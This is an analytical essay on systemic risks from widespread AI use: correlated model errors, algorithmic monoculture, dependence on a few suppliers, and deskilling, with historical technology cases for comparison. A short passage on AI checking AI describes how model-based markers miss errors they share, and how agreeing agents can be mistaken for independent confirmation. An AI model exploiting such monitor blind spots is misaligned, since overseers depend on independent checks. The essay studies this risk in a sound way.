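A single car can kill, so cars were never harmless in small numbers. They belong here because each car became much safer while the total number of deaths rose. The statistician R. J. Smeed noticed the pattern when he compared accident rates in different countries (Smeed (1949), in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*). His rule, later known as Smeed's law, is

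D = 0.0003 × (n × p²)^(1/3)

where D is road deaths per year, n is the number of motor vehicles and p is the population. For a country of 50 million people, the formula gives about 4,070 deaths a year with one million vehicles and 8,140 with eight million. Total deaths double, while deaths per 10,000 vehicles fall from 41 to 10.

Eight times as many vehicles means about 64 times as many pairs that could collide. Deaths rose much more slowly than that because people adapted by building better roads, setting traffic rules and gaining experience as drivers and pedestrians.

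Total road deaths can rise while deaths per vehicle fall, if the number of vehicles grows fast enough. Commercial Motor's *One in Four Chance of Road Accident* gives 144,000 licensed vehicles in Britain in 1910 and 4,621,000 in 1951, an increase of 8.8% a year. Deaths per vehicle generally fall by about 5% a year, according to a 2004 textbook chapter from Science Serving Society. At those rates, total deaths rise by about 3.4% a year. The Commercial Motor article put Britain's road deaths at 4,360 a year. Matching that total in 1910 would have required one death for every 33 motor vehicles, so the total almost certainly rose.

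Smeed's law described the road deaths of its period, but it eventually stopped holding. From about 1970, total road deaths fell in most rich countries even as traffic kept growing, after governments introduced seat belts, drink-driving laws and safer roads.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that societies can easily change a technology early on, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, other things have come to depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. He called this problem the "dilemma of control" and the growing dependence "entrenchment."

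| Technology | Harm of one unit | First credible warning | Effective action | How far the harm was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Too small to detect | 1922 | US phase-down from 1973 | New exposure fell fast; people exposed as children keep the damage |
| CFCs | Too small to detect | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone recovers over many decades |
| Antibiotics | Usually a benefit | 1945 | Global plan in 2015, unevenly carried out | Not reversed; deaths forecast to rise |
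| Texas corn | A saving in labour | 1961 abroad, 1969 in the US | New seed for 1971 | Almost completely, within a year |
| Cars | Occasionally fatal | The first fatal accidents | Safety laws, mainly from the 1960s | Total deaths fell in rich countries from about 1970 |

Collingridge's claim that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used is better supported by these cases than his claim that its harms are hard to foresee. Experts foresaw the harm of leaded petrol before anyone could buy it, and Fleming foresaw resistance to penicillin. They lacked proof, and in 1925 the leaded petrol industry put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to wait. The claim about foresight still holds in a weaker form, because a forecast that nobody can yet confirm rarely persuades a government to give up a visible benefit.

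Corn shows that a widely adopted technology is not necessarily entrenched. Of the five cases, corn had the most complete adoption when trouble came, but it was the easiest to reverse because farmers buy new hybrid seed every year and the old way of producing it still worked. Entrenchment depends a good deal on whether people still have an earlier method they can return to.

Collingridge's remedies reflect this. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, and to be wary of large units that take years to build. He also worried about a single expert dominating a field, and used Kehoe as his example. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence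 over powerful companies and ministries. That was arguably the harder problem with leaded petrol.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases are on the list because they went wrong. They show that mass adoption can turn a tolerable product into a serious public harm, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

Many technologies improve as they spread. A telephone is useless until other people have one. With vaccines, outbreaks die out once coverage passes a threshold. If each person with a disease would infect four others in a population with no immunity, that threshold is three quarters of people for a fully effective vaccine, because at that coverage each case infects only one other person. Vaccines also reduce the harm from antibiotic resistance, and *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* names infant immunisation among the main reasons for the fall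 in children's deaths from resistant infections. Someone who chose only cases like these could just as easily argue that AI will become safer with every new user.

Resistance easily meets the severity criterion in OpenAI's framework, but the corn blight, which cost $1 billion, falls well short. None of the five disasters threatened a permanent loss of human control, so they are precedents for a severe crisis at most.

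*Social Control of Technological Risks* (*UCLA Law Review*) finds that societies have managed technological risks better when they understood the cause, when they could build precautions into equipment and routines, or when the danger came from research rather than later use. They have done worse when the risk depended heavily on how people responded to the technology, or when the technology's capabilities were diffuse and poorly defined. Both of these conditions apply to general-purpose AI.

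Software leaves no residue in blood or air, which gives AI a large advantage over lead and CFCs. A bank that switches off a faulty lending model stops the model's errors the same day, although the people it turned down may stay poorer for years. But as with lead and CFCs, small harms to very many users are hard to detect, and harder still once there are few non-users left to compare. Much of what we know about AI use also comes from the companies that sell it, and there is no equivalent of the blood test for lead.

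AI use resembles antibiotic use in that each user benefits while some of the harm falls on others. Heavy use of one model gives attackers a reason to learn its weaknesses, much as heavy use of a drug favours resistant bacteria. Nobody can recall a resistant strain, but a developer can correct a model for all of its customers at once.

AI use resembles corn growing in its concentration, since many firms buy their AI from the same two suppliers. Whether the analogy holds for algorithms depends on how often different users' systems make the same mistakes. Corn growers also had a tested alternative ready by the next season, but a hospital that has dismissed its triage nurses would not have one.

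Of the five cases, cars best illustrate the danger of judging AI one system at a time. If a new model makes half as many errors per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, the total number of errors rises fivefold. Police forces count road deaths, so governments could see the total and act on it, but nobody keeps a comparable count of harm from AI. The five cases are a poor guide to job losses from AI, and import competition from China is a closer precedent.

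AI has also spread and changed faster than any of them. Leaded petrol took 14 years to reach 70% of the American market and remained the same substance throughout. ChatGPT reached its present audience in about four years, and OpenAI replaced the models behind it several times in that period. A long-term study of ChatGPT, of the kind the 1926 committee wanted, would have covered models that were no longer in use.

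## Correlated failure of widely used models

Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance of a serious software failure each year. If their systems are independent, about ten hospitals fail in a typical year, and more than 20 fail less than once every 500 years. If they all run the same software, and a single fault would bring it down everywhere, the expected number of failures is still ten a year, but on average no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 fail together in the other year.

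The two cases differ greatly in their worst year. If each working hospital can take a third more patients than usual, as in the earlier example, patients go without beds once more than 250 hospitals are down. That would happen about once a century if the hospitals shared software, and practically never if they were independent. A regulator who looked only at average failures per year would see no difference, and neither would a hospital manager, because each hospital's own risk is 1% either way.

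Splitting the hospitals equally among ten unrelated suppliers makes failures more frequent but smaller. In about one year in ten, at least one supplier fails, and each failure takes down 100 hospitals. The beds would run out only if three suppliers failed at the same time. Three failures within the same year, which is more likely than three at once, would still happen only about once in 9,000 years.

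One cause of correlated failure is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where the 1970 corn blight is an example of the danger of monoculture.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Most real systems fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. Their correlation, r, measures the overlap in their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Suppose N systems each make errors with variance s², which measures how widely the errors spread, and r is the average correlation between pairs of systems. The variance of their average error is

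(1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

We can split each system's error into a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s², and a part it shares with the others, with variance r·s². The separate parts vary in sign, so they tend to cancel out in the average, and the first term shrinks as N grows. The shared part is the same in every system, so it doesn't cancel, and adding users can't remove the second term.

If s² is 1 and there are 100 systems, the variance is 0.01 when r = 0. When r = 0.5, it is 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505, about 50 times as much. With a million systems, it would still be just over 0.5. So 100 systems with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much independent judgement as two uncorrelated systems.

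When there are many users, even a small correlation makes the number of failures vary much more. In the hospital example, the standard deviation of the yearly number of failures is about 3 if the hospitals are independent and about 100 if they always fail together. With a correlation of only 0.05, it is 22.

### Why firms choose the same model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms may have good reason to adopt the same algorithm even if this leaves all of them worse off. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Their own evaluators make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they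 get the same ranking.

For example, suppose there are three candidates, one strong and two equally weak. A firm's own evaluator ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 20% of the time. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. (These figures are invented.) A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| The firm uses | Its rival uses its own evaluator | Its rival uses the algorithm |
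|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 41.25% | 38% |
| The algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

A firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both adopt it, and each has a 40% chance, compared with 41.25% if both had kept their own evaluators.

This is because two evaluators give the strong candidate a second chance. If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss her when it ranks her last, which happens 20% of the time. If they use their own evaluators, the first firm misses her half the time, but the second firm then finds her 65% of the time, so both miss her only 17.5% of the time.

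Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for some standard models of noisy ranking, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap, however accurate the evaluators are. The losses in their examples are small. In one, the quality of the people hired falls by about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In other models, sharing a ranking makes no difference or helps.

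Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on how far the total quality of hires can fall below the best possible when each firm chooses the ranking that suits it. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If a ranking is at least as likely to put the better of any two candidates ahead as behind, quality can fall by at most a factor of two. If a biased ranking can be up to twice as likely to put the worse candidate ahead, the limit is a factor of five. With no restriction on bias, that factor can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

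A slightly worse set of hires is far from catastrophic, but the 2021 result shows that firms can't be relied on to keep their systems different, even when they would benefit from it. They have even less reason to do so when a joint failure would mainly harm other people.

### Whether monoculture shuts people out

A common complaint about monoculture is that a person rejected by one firm will be rejected by every firm. Raghavan has since criticized this argument. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. If two firms share an algorithm, the runner-up at the first is the top remaining candidate at the second. With three candidates, two jobs, and no information about how the algorithms rank people, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether or not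 the firms share an algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture gives people too little control over their prospects, or too much. A single algorithm gives everyone one target to game, while separate algorithms reward people who can send out many applications. They conclude that these considerations don't clearly favour either system, which seems right.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of exploration more seriously. Suppose a recruitment platform learns from experience which kinds of candidate do well, and always recommends the kind with the best record so far. If a good kind of candidate has a few unlucky early results, the platform stops recommending them and never gets the data that would correct the mistake. Several platforms that don't share data are less likely to all stop recommending the same kind of candidate. In simulations of 1,000 successive choices between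 two options, Hedden and Raghavan found that a single shared pool of information more often failed to identify the better option than separate pools did.

The reply about exclusion works for jobs because someone has to fill them. It works much less well for loans, since every bank can reduce its lending at once, and it doesn't work for medicine, since missing one patient's cancer doesn't give another patient a correct diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people lose out under monoculture if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score, but they object that this assumes the number of jobs can vary. The number of loans and correct diagnoses, however, can vary.

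Their other main defence of monoculture is that society could combine many algorithms into one "ensemble" that averages their scores. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did, and clearly better ones than an ordinary shared algorithm did. They doubt that building an ensemble would always be practical. It would also leave every user dependent on one system, so it would improve everyday accuracy without removing the risk that all users fail at once.

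### How often models make the same mistakes

Firms that buy models from different suppliers could still fail together if those models are similar. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied the hypothesis that systems built from the same data or the same underlying model tend to fail the same people.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of correlated failure in language models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford. They also used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Finally, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

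Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

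When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also agreed more often. But accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

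This weakens the hope that better models will fail together less often. Better models still make fewer mistakes in total, and some of the extra agreement may have an innocent explanation. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may tend to give the same near misses.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had judged independently. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job. When each firm could hire only one person, firms hired the best people by using the latest models from several companies. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

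### What counts as too much agreement

All the students in a class can get the hardest exam question wrong without copying from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, apply this reasoning to the data that Kim and colleagues used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then calculated how often the models would agree if only these two factors mattered. Measured against this baseline, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

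This is inconclusive because difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers. In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues first included only OpenAI's models, which appeared almost unrelated because any question they all got wrong looked hard. As they added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right, the similarity between OpenAI's models reappeared. So if all the available models share a blind spot, this method will classify it as difficulty. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is correct for HELM. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

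The cause of the models' agreement matters less for a hospital system than for the theory of monoculture. If every hospital's model misreads the same scan, the patients are equally badly off whether the models are similar or the scan was hard. But the cause affects which remedy works. Buying from different suppliers helps if the models share a quirk, but does little if the scan is hard for every model. The cause also affects how much of the harm to blame on AI, since human doctors might have missed a hard scan too.

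### Forecasts and the people who read them

Errors that models share become more dangerous if people copy them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested for both shared errors and copying, using questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three companies, to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. All three tended to overestimate it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the variance formula, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces error variance by only 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, which Spiro considers typical of human forecasters, the reduction would be 53%.

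The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro subtracts the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast, so the same outcome enters every model's error. Two forecasters who independently answer "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. His figure of 0.2 for humans also comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is only rough.

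To test whether people had picked up the models' errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth as news came in. Once he allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' forecasts was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

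This result is weak evidence that people don't adopt AI errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It looked at forecasts from early 2023, when few people had been using ChatGPT for long. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. A loan officer with a hundred files to clear might defer more.

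Spiro also compared the kinds of question that humans and models got wrong. The two patterns were similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87, but not afterwards. He suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. The comparison covered only five categories of question, so the evidence is weak, but if he is right, AI may reinforce errors that people already share.

### Checking one model with another

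A company that uses one AI system to check another's work can miss mistakes that both would make. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark the other models' answers. These markers gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a marker accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes a similar danger inside a single organisation. Agents built on similar models may all be vulnerable to the same inputs, which the report calls "monoculture collapse". It also warns that agents may reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, and that the organisation may then mistake their agreement for confirmation. The report is a guide to finding such problems and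 doesn't estimate how often they occur or how much damage they do.

### Training models that fail differently

Developers could try to produce several accurate models that rarely fail on the same case. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when this is possible if all the models must learn from one dataset. Its results are mathematical and concern models that sort cases into two classes, such as ill and healthy.

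Some errors come from chance in the training process, which usually starts from random numbers. Retraining with new random numbers can produce a model that makes different mistakes. If three models each have a 10% chance of misdiagnosing a particular patient, and these chances are independent, all three will misdiagnose the patient only 0.1% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that joint errors also shrink exponentially with the number of models if the training method is "replicable", meaning that it nearly always produces the same model from different samples of data when the random numbers stay the same. Since the sample hardly affects the result, most of the variation between models must come from the random numbers, which a developer can change at will.

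Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining can't fix them. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual form of a disease, and the dataset contains 1,000 patients. The chance that none of them has that form is 37%, in which case every model trained on the dataset may miss such patients. With 5,000 patients in the dataset, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, collecting more data is the only solution.

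A hospital group that retrains one supplier's model several times may get less protection against correlated failure than it expects. Adding a second supplier would help only if its training data covered what the first supplier's data lacked, but the big AI companies all train on large parts of the public internet, so their data may have the same gaps.

### From shared mistakes to a catastrophe

Researchers have measured correlated mistakes on exam questions, résumés and forecasts. None of these studies observed a shared model failing across an essential service, so the claim that such a failure could cause a society-wide crisis is an inference that depends on several further assumptions.

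A correlated failure would have to affect many people to be catastrophic. Many shared blind spots are narrow, because the groups missing from a dataset tend to be small. A model that made serious mistakes on ordinary patients would probably make them in trials too. A widespread failure is therefore more likely to come from a change that makes ordinary cases unfamiliar everywhere at once, such as a new disease or a sudden recession. A faulty update or an attack could also cause one. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who say something like this has already happened in lending, where converging methods of assessing credit failed together when the economy changed.

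The model would also need enough authority to do harm before anyone stepped in. If it only suggests which patients a doctor should see first, and nurses independently catch nine in ten of its bad suggestions, a shared error harms a tenth as many people as it would if the model set the order itself and nobody checked it. The failure would also have to outlast the service's reserves.

| Service | What the shared model would have to do without approval | What would have to run out |
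|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Decide who gets treated first, or set drug doses | Beds and staff at unaffected hospitals |
| Payments | Block transactions that it classes as fraud | Cash and other ways to pay |
| Electricity | Control power stations or switch lines | Reserve generating capacity |
| Lending | Refuse or withdraw credit | Borrowers' savings |

Hospitals, payments and electricity could reach a crisis within hours or days, while lending would probably take weeks or months. In each case, the model, or several models with the same flaw, would have to run a large part of the national service. A supplier's outage could stop these services even if the model made no mistakes. In financial markets, AI traders could worsen the damage by reacting to one another's trades.

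We know little about how close any country is to these conditions. Ramp's figures show that many American firms pay the same two AI suppliers, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that having two suppliers provides less variety than one might expect. But the figures don't show which models make decisions in hospitals or power grids, or whether a person has to approve those decisions. Existing audits don't provide this information either. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but, as Kim and colleagues note, researchers have studied relatively little about what happens when several firms use the same algorithm.

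## Dependence on AI and the loss of alternatives

If a hospital relies on AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first and the supplier fails, the hospital can switch to another supplier or have its nurses take over. The disruption becomes lasting only if no other supplier is ready and the nurses who once did the work no longer can.

Adoption mainly affects the substitutes and the skills. Suppose a supplier has a 10% chance each year of a failure that lasts for weeks. While few hospitals use AI, a hospital has a 20% chance of finding no substitute in time and a 10% chance that its nurses can't cope. If these chances are independent, the hospital is left without triage about once in 500 years (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002). Once most hospitals use the same supplier and few nurses still practise triage, the two chances might be 80% and 90%. The hospital is then left without triage about once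 in 14 years, although the supplier is exactly as reliable as before. (These figures are invented.)

### When a supplier fails

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is one of the clearest cases of a single supplier's mistake reaching customers everywhere, though it did not involve a language model. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers against attack. Windows machines that received it crashed and kept restarting. *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown* (Foley, 2024) lists airlines, hospitals, banks, trains, broadcasters and shops among those affected.

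Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were disproportionately wide because many companies that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

The outage was costly and disruptive, but it was not a catastrophe. Engineers knew which update had caused it, and Microsoft published instructions and scripts for repairing machines by hand. More than 99% of Windows machines still worked, and the affected organisations still had staff who knew their jobs. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* reported that a significant number of the machines were soon running again, though Foley expected the clean-up to take weeks or even months.

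Recovery would be harder if an attacker had also destroyed the data. Andrew Bailey heads the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the largest economies, and he has told those regulators to prepare for this. According to the Hindustan Times, he wrote that banks should plan for simultaneous disruption across firms that share technology and be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

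### What it takes to switch models

Users can also lose an AI supplier for reasons other than a technical fault. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and cited national security. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order.

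Most users could easily switch to another model. New sessions ran on the customer's default model or on another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, according to 9to5Mac. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and companies that had built it into their own software got errors until they chose another model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The suspension was not a catastrophe, because Anthropic's other models kept working and Fable 5 was so new that few organisations could have built essential services around it.

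A second supplier would not necessarily have helped. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Contracts with both firms protect a company well against a technical fault at one of them, but much less against a government that restricts both.

The US military found it hard to replace Claude, Anthropic's family of models, after a dispute about safeguards on military use. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying that competing models "are just behind" for specialised government work, which made an abrupt switch difficult. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and set a six-month phase-out. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer then said it would take more than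 a month just to start replacing the tools used in operations in Iran, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) adds that recertifying systems could take months. Some users were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute ended. One anonymous contractor complained that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The complaint is weak evidence about Grok's quality, but it shows how attached some users had become to Claude.

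By contrast, a manager at the legal-technology firm FTI Technology said the firm would simply switch to an OpenAI model if the dispute worried a client (*Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge*, from Bloomberg Government). The difference probably has less to do with the models than with the settings in which they are used. A hospital changing its triage model would be closer to the Pentagon than to FTI, since it would have to test the new model on its own patients, satisfy its regulator and retrain its staff.

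An organisation that has arranged a backup AI supplier may still find that the supplier is full when it is needed. Suppose two suppliers each handle half of a country's AI use, and each could handle a fifth more than it does now. If one fails, the other can take on only a fifth of the lost work, leaving the remaining four fifths without a supplier. A backup contract that would protect one bank can't protect all of them at once. The backup model may also make many of the same mistakes as the model it replaces.

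Financial regulators already treat a lack of substitutes as a danger. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine et al., 2025), a report for the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, lists this lack as one of five sources of systemic risk. In a ranking based on judgement rather than measurement, the report places the small number of providers second among the features of AI that could worsen such risks, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI systems.

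### Whether AI users lose their skills

If no substitute is ready, people have to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI might make them worse at it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and in the three months after.

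Before the doctors started using the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without the tool.

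But at the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more were men. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably still distort the result. She also points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect what they found. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

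In the same study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as many trials suggest, the later patients may have had fewer of them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing AI-assisted work with the unassisted work of doctors whom AI had already made worse.

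Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably still had their skills. They had 28 years of experience on average and were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. Attention might recover soon after the AI is gone, whereas people have to relearn a skill they have forgotten.

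A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens after doctors lose the AI tool. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

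| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial is too small to rule out a modest loss, especially since three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

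The rest of the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI went on to do better colonoscopies, but it compared only six doctors. In the Polish and Norwegian studies, the doctors still steered the camera and looked for growths themselves, so neither study shows what happens to people who have stopped doing a job for years or who never learned it.

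Italy's ban on ChatGPT let researchers see what happens when a whole country suddenly loses an AI tool. The Italian data protection authority blocked the chatbot on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban later that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared Italians with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban began and the four after.

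Less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. The effect then shrank. Experienced programmers' overall output didn't change systematically, but they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that users who belonged to an organisation were 50% less likely to release software on the first two working days, but recovered quickly. The results depend on how one measures output.

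The ban on ChatGPT was a mild test of dependence. ChatGPT had been out for only four months, so hardly anyone had had time to lose a skill by relying on it. Programmers could also use other AI tools, such as Claude and GitHub Copilot, or get around the ban with software that hid their location. The ban is therefore better evidence about whether people can find substitutes for an AI tool than about whether they lose skills by using one.

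### Hysteresis

It is usually easy to stop using AI early on. Zhou's hospital tried an AI colonoscopy tool for three months, saw no improvement in detection, and stopped using it. Stopping is harder if the old way of working has disappeared. This is an example of hysteresis, where undoing a change takes more than reversing its cause.

Suppose a country has 100 hospitals, each with ten specialist triage nurses, and AI would save each hospital $100,000 a year. The college that trains these nurses needs at least 40 hospitals to employ them. Until adoption passes 60%, the college stays open, and a hospital that regrets its choice can hire new graduates. When the 61st hospital switches, the college closes. Nurses retire or forget what they knew, and within five years every hospital uses AI. (These figures are also invented.)

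Keeping 40 hospitals on human triage would have cost $4 million a year in lost savings, or $20 million over the five years. Returning those hospitals to human triage later would cost $100 million, five times as much. Reopening the college would cost $40 million, and training 400 nurses at $150,000 each would cost $60 million. If training takes three years, the hospitals would also have to rely on the AI for that long, whatever faults it has.

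Hysteresis also means that hospitals may keep using AI after their original reason for choosing it has gone. The $100 million comes to $2.5 million per hospital, or $250,000 a year if spread over ten years. Suppose the supplier raises its price until AI triage costs each hospital $100,000 a year more than nurses. A hospital that still had its nurses would keep them, but one that had lost them would stay with AI because switching back would cost more than it saved. Two countries could therefore face the same price for the same model, and one would use nurses while the other used AI.

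As with antibiotics, each hospital gains from its own choice, while most of the harm from closing the college falls on others. How hard it is to go back depends on how hard it is to retrain staff. If nurses could relearn triage in a week, the dependence would be easy to reverse. Neither colonoscopy study measured how long it takes to restore a skill after years without practice.

### When a lost skill is still needed

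Societies lose skills all the time, usually without harm. Few people today can shoe a horse or navigate by the stars, and keeping every old skill alive would waste a lot of work. In medicine, patients could die if they had to see human doctors who were less accurate than AI just to keep those doctors in practice.

This reply works for most skills. Cars don't all break down on the same morning, and someone whose calculator breaks can buy another or work the sum out on paper. But the reply fails if the new system can break down for many users at once, no substitute can take over, and the service can't wait for people to relearn the work. For example, a hospital can't put off emergency triage for three years while it trains nurses.

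The reply also fails if people need the old skill to check the new system. Someone who never learned to read a scan is unlikely to notice when a model misreads one. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that good performance in normal times can lead people to trust AI too much, which makes oversight harder. A fault could then harm patients for years without an outage to reveal it.

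## Herding by AI systems in financial markets

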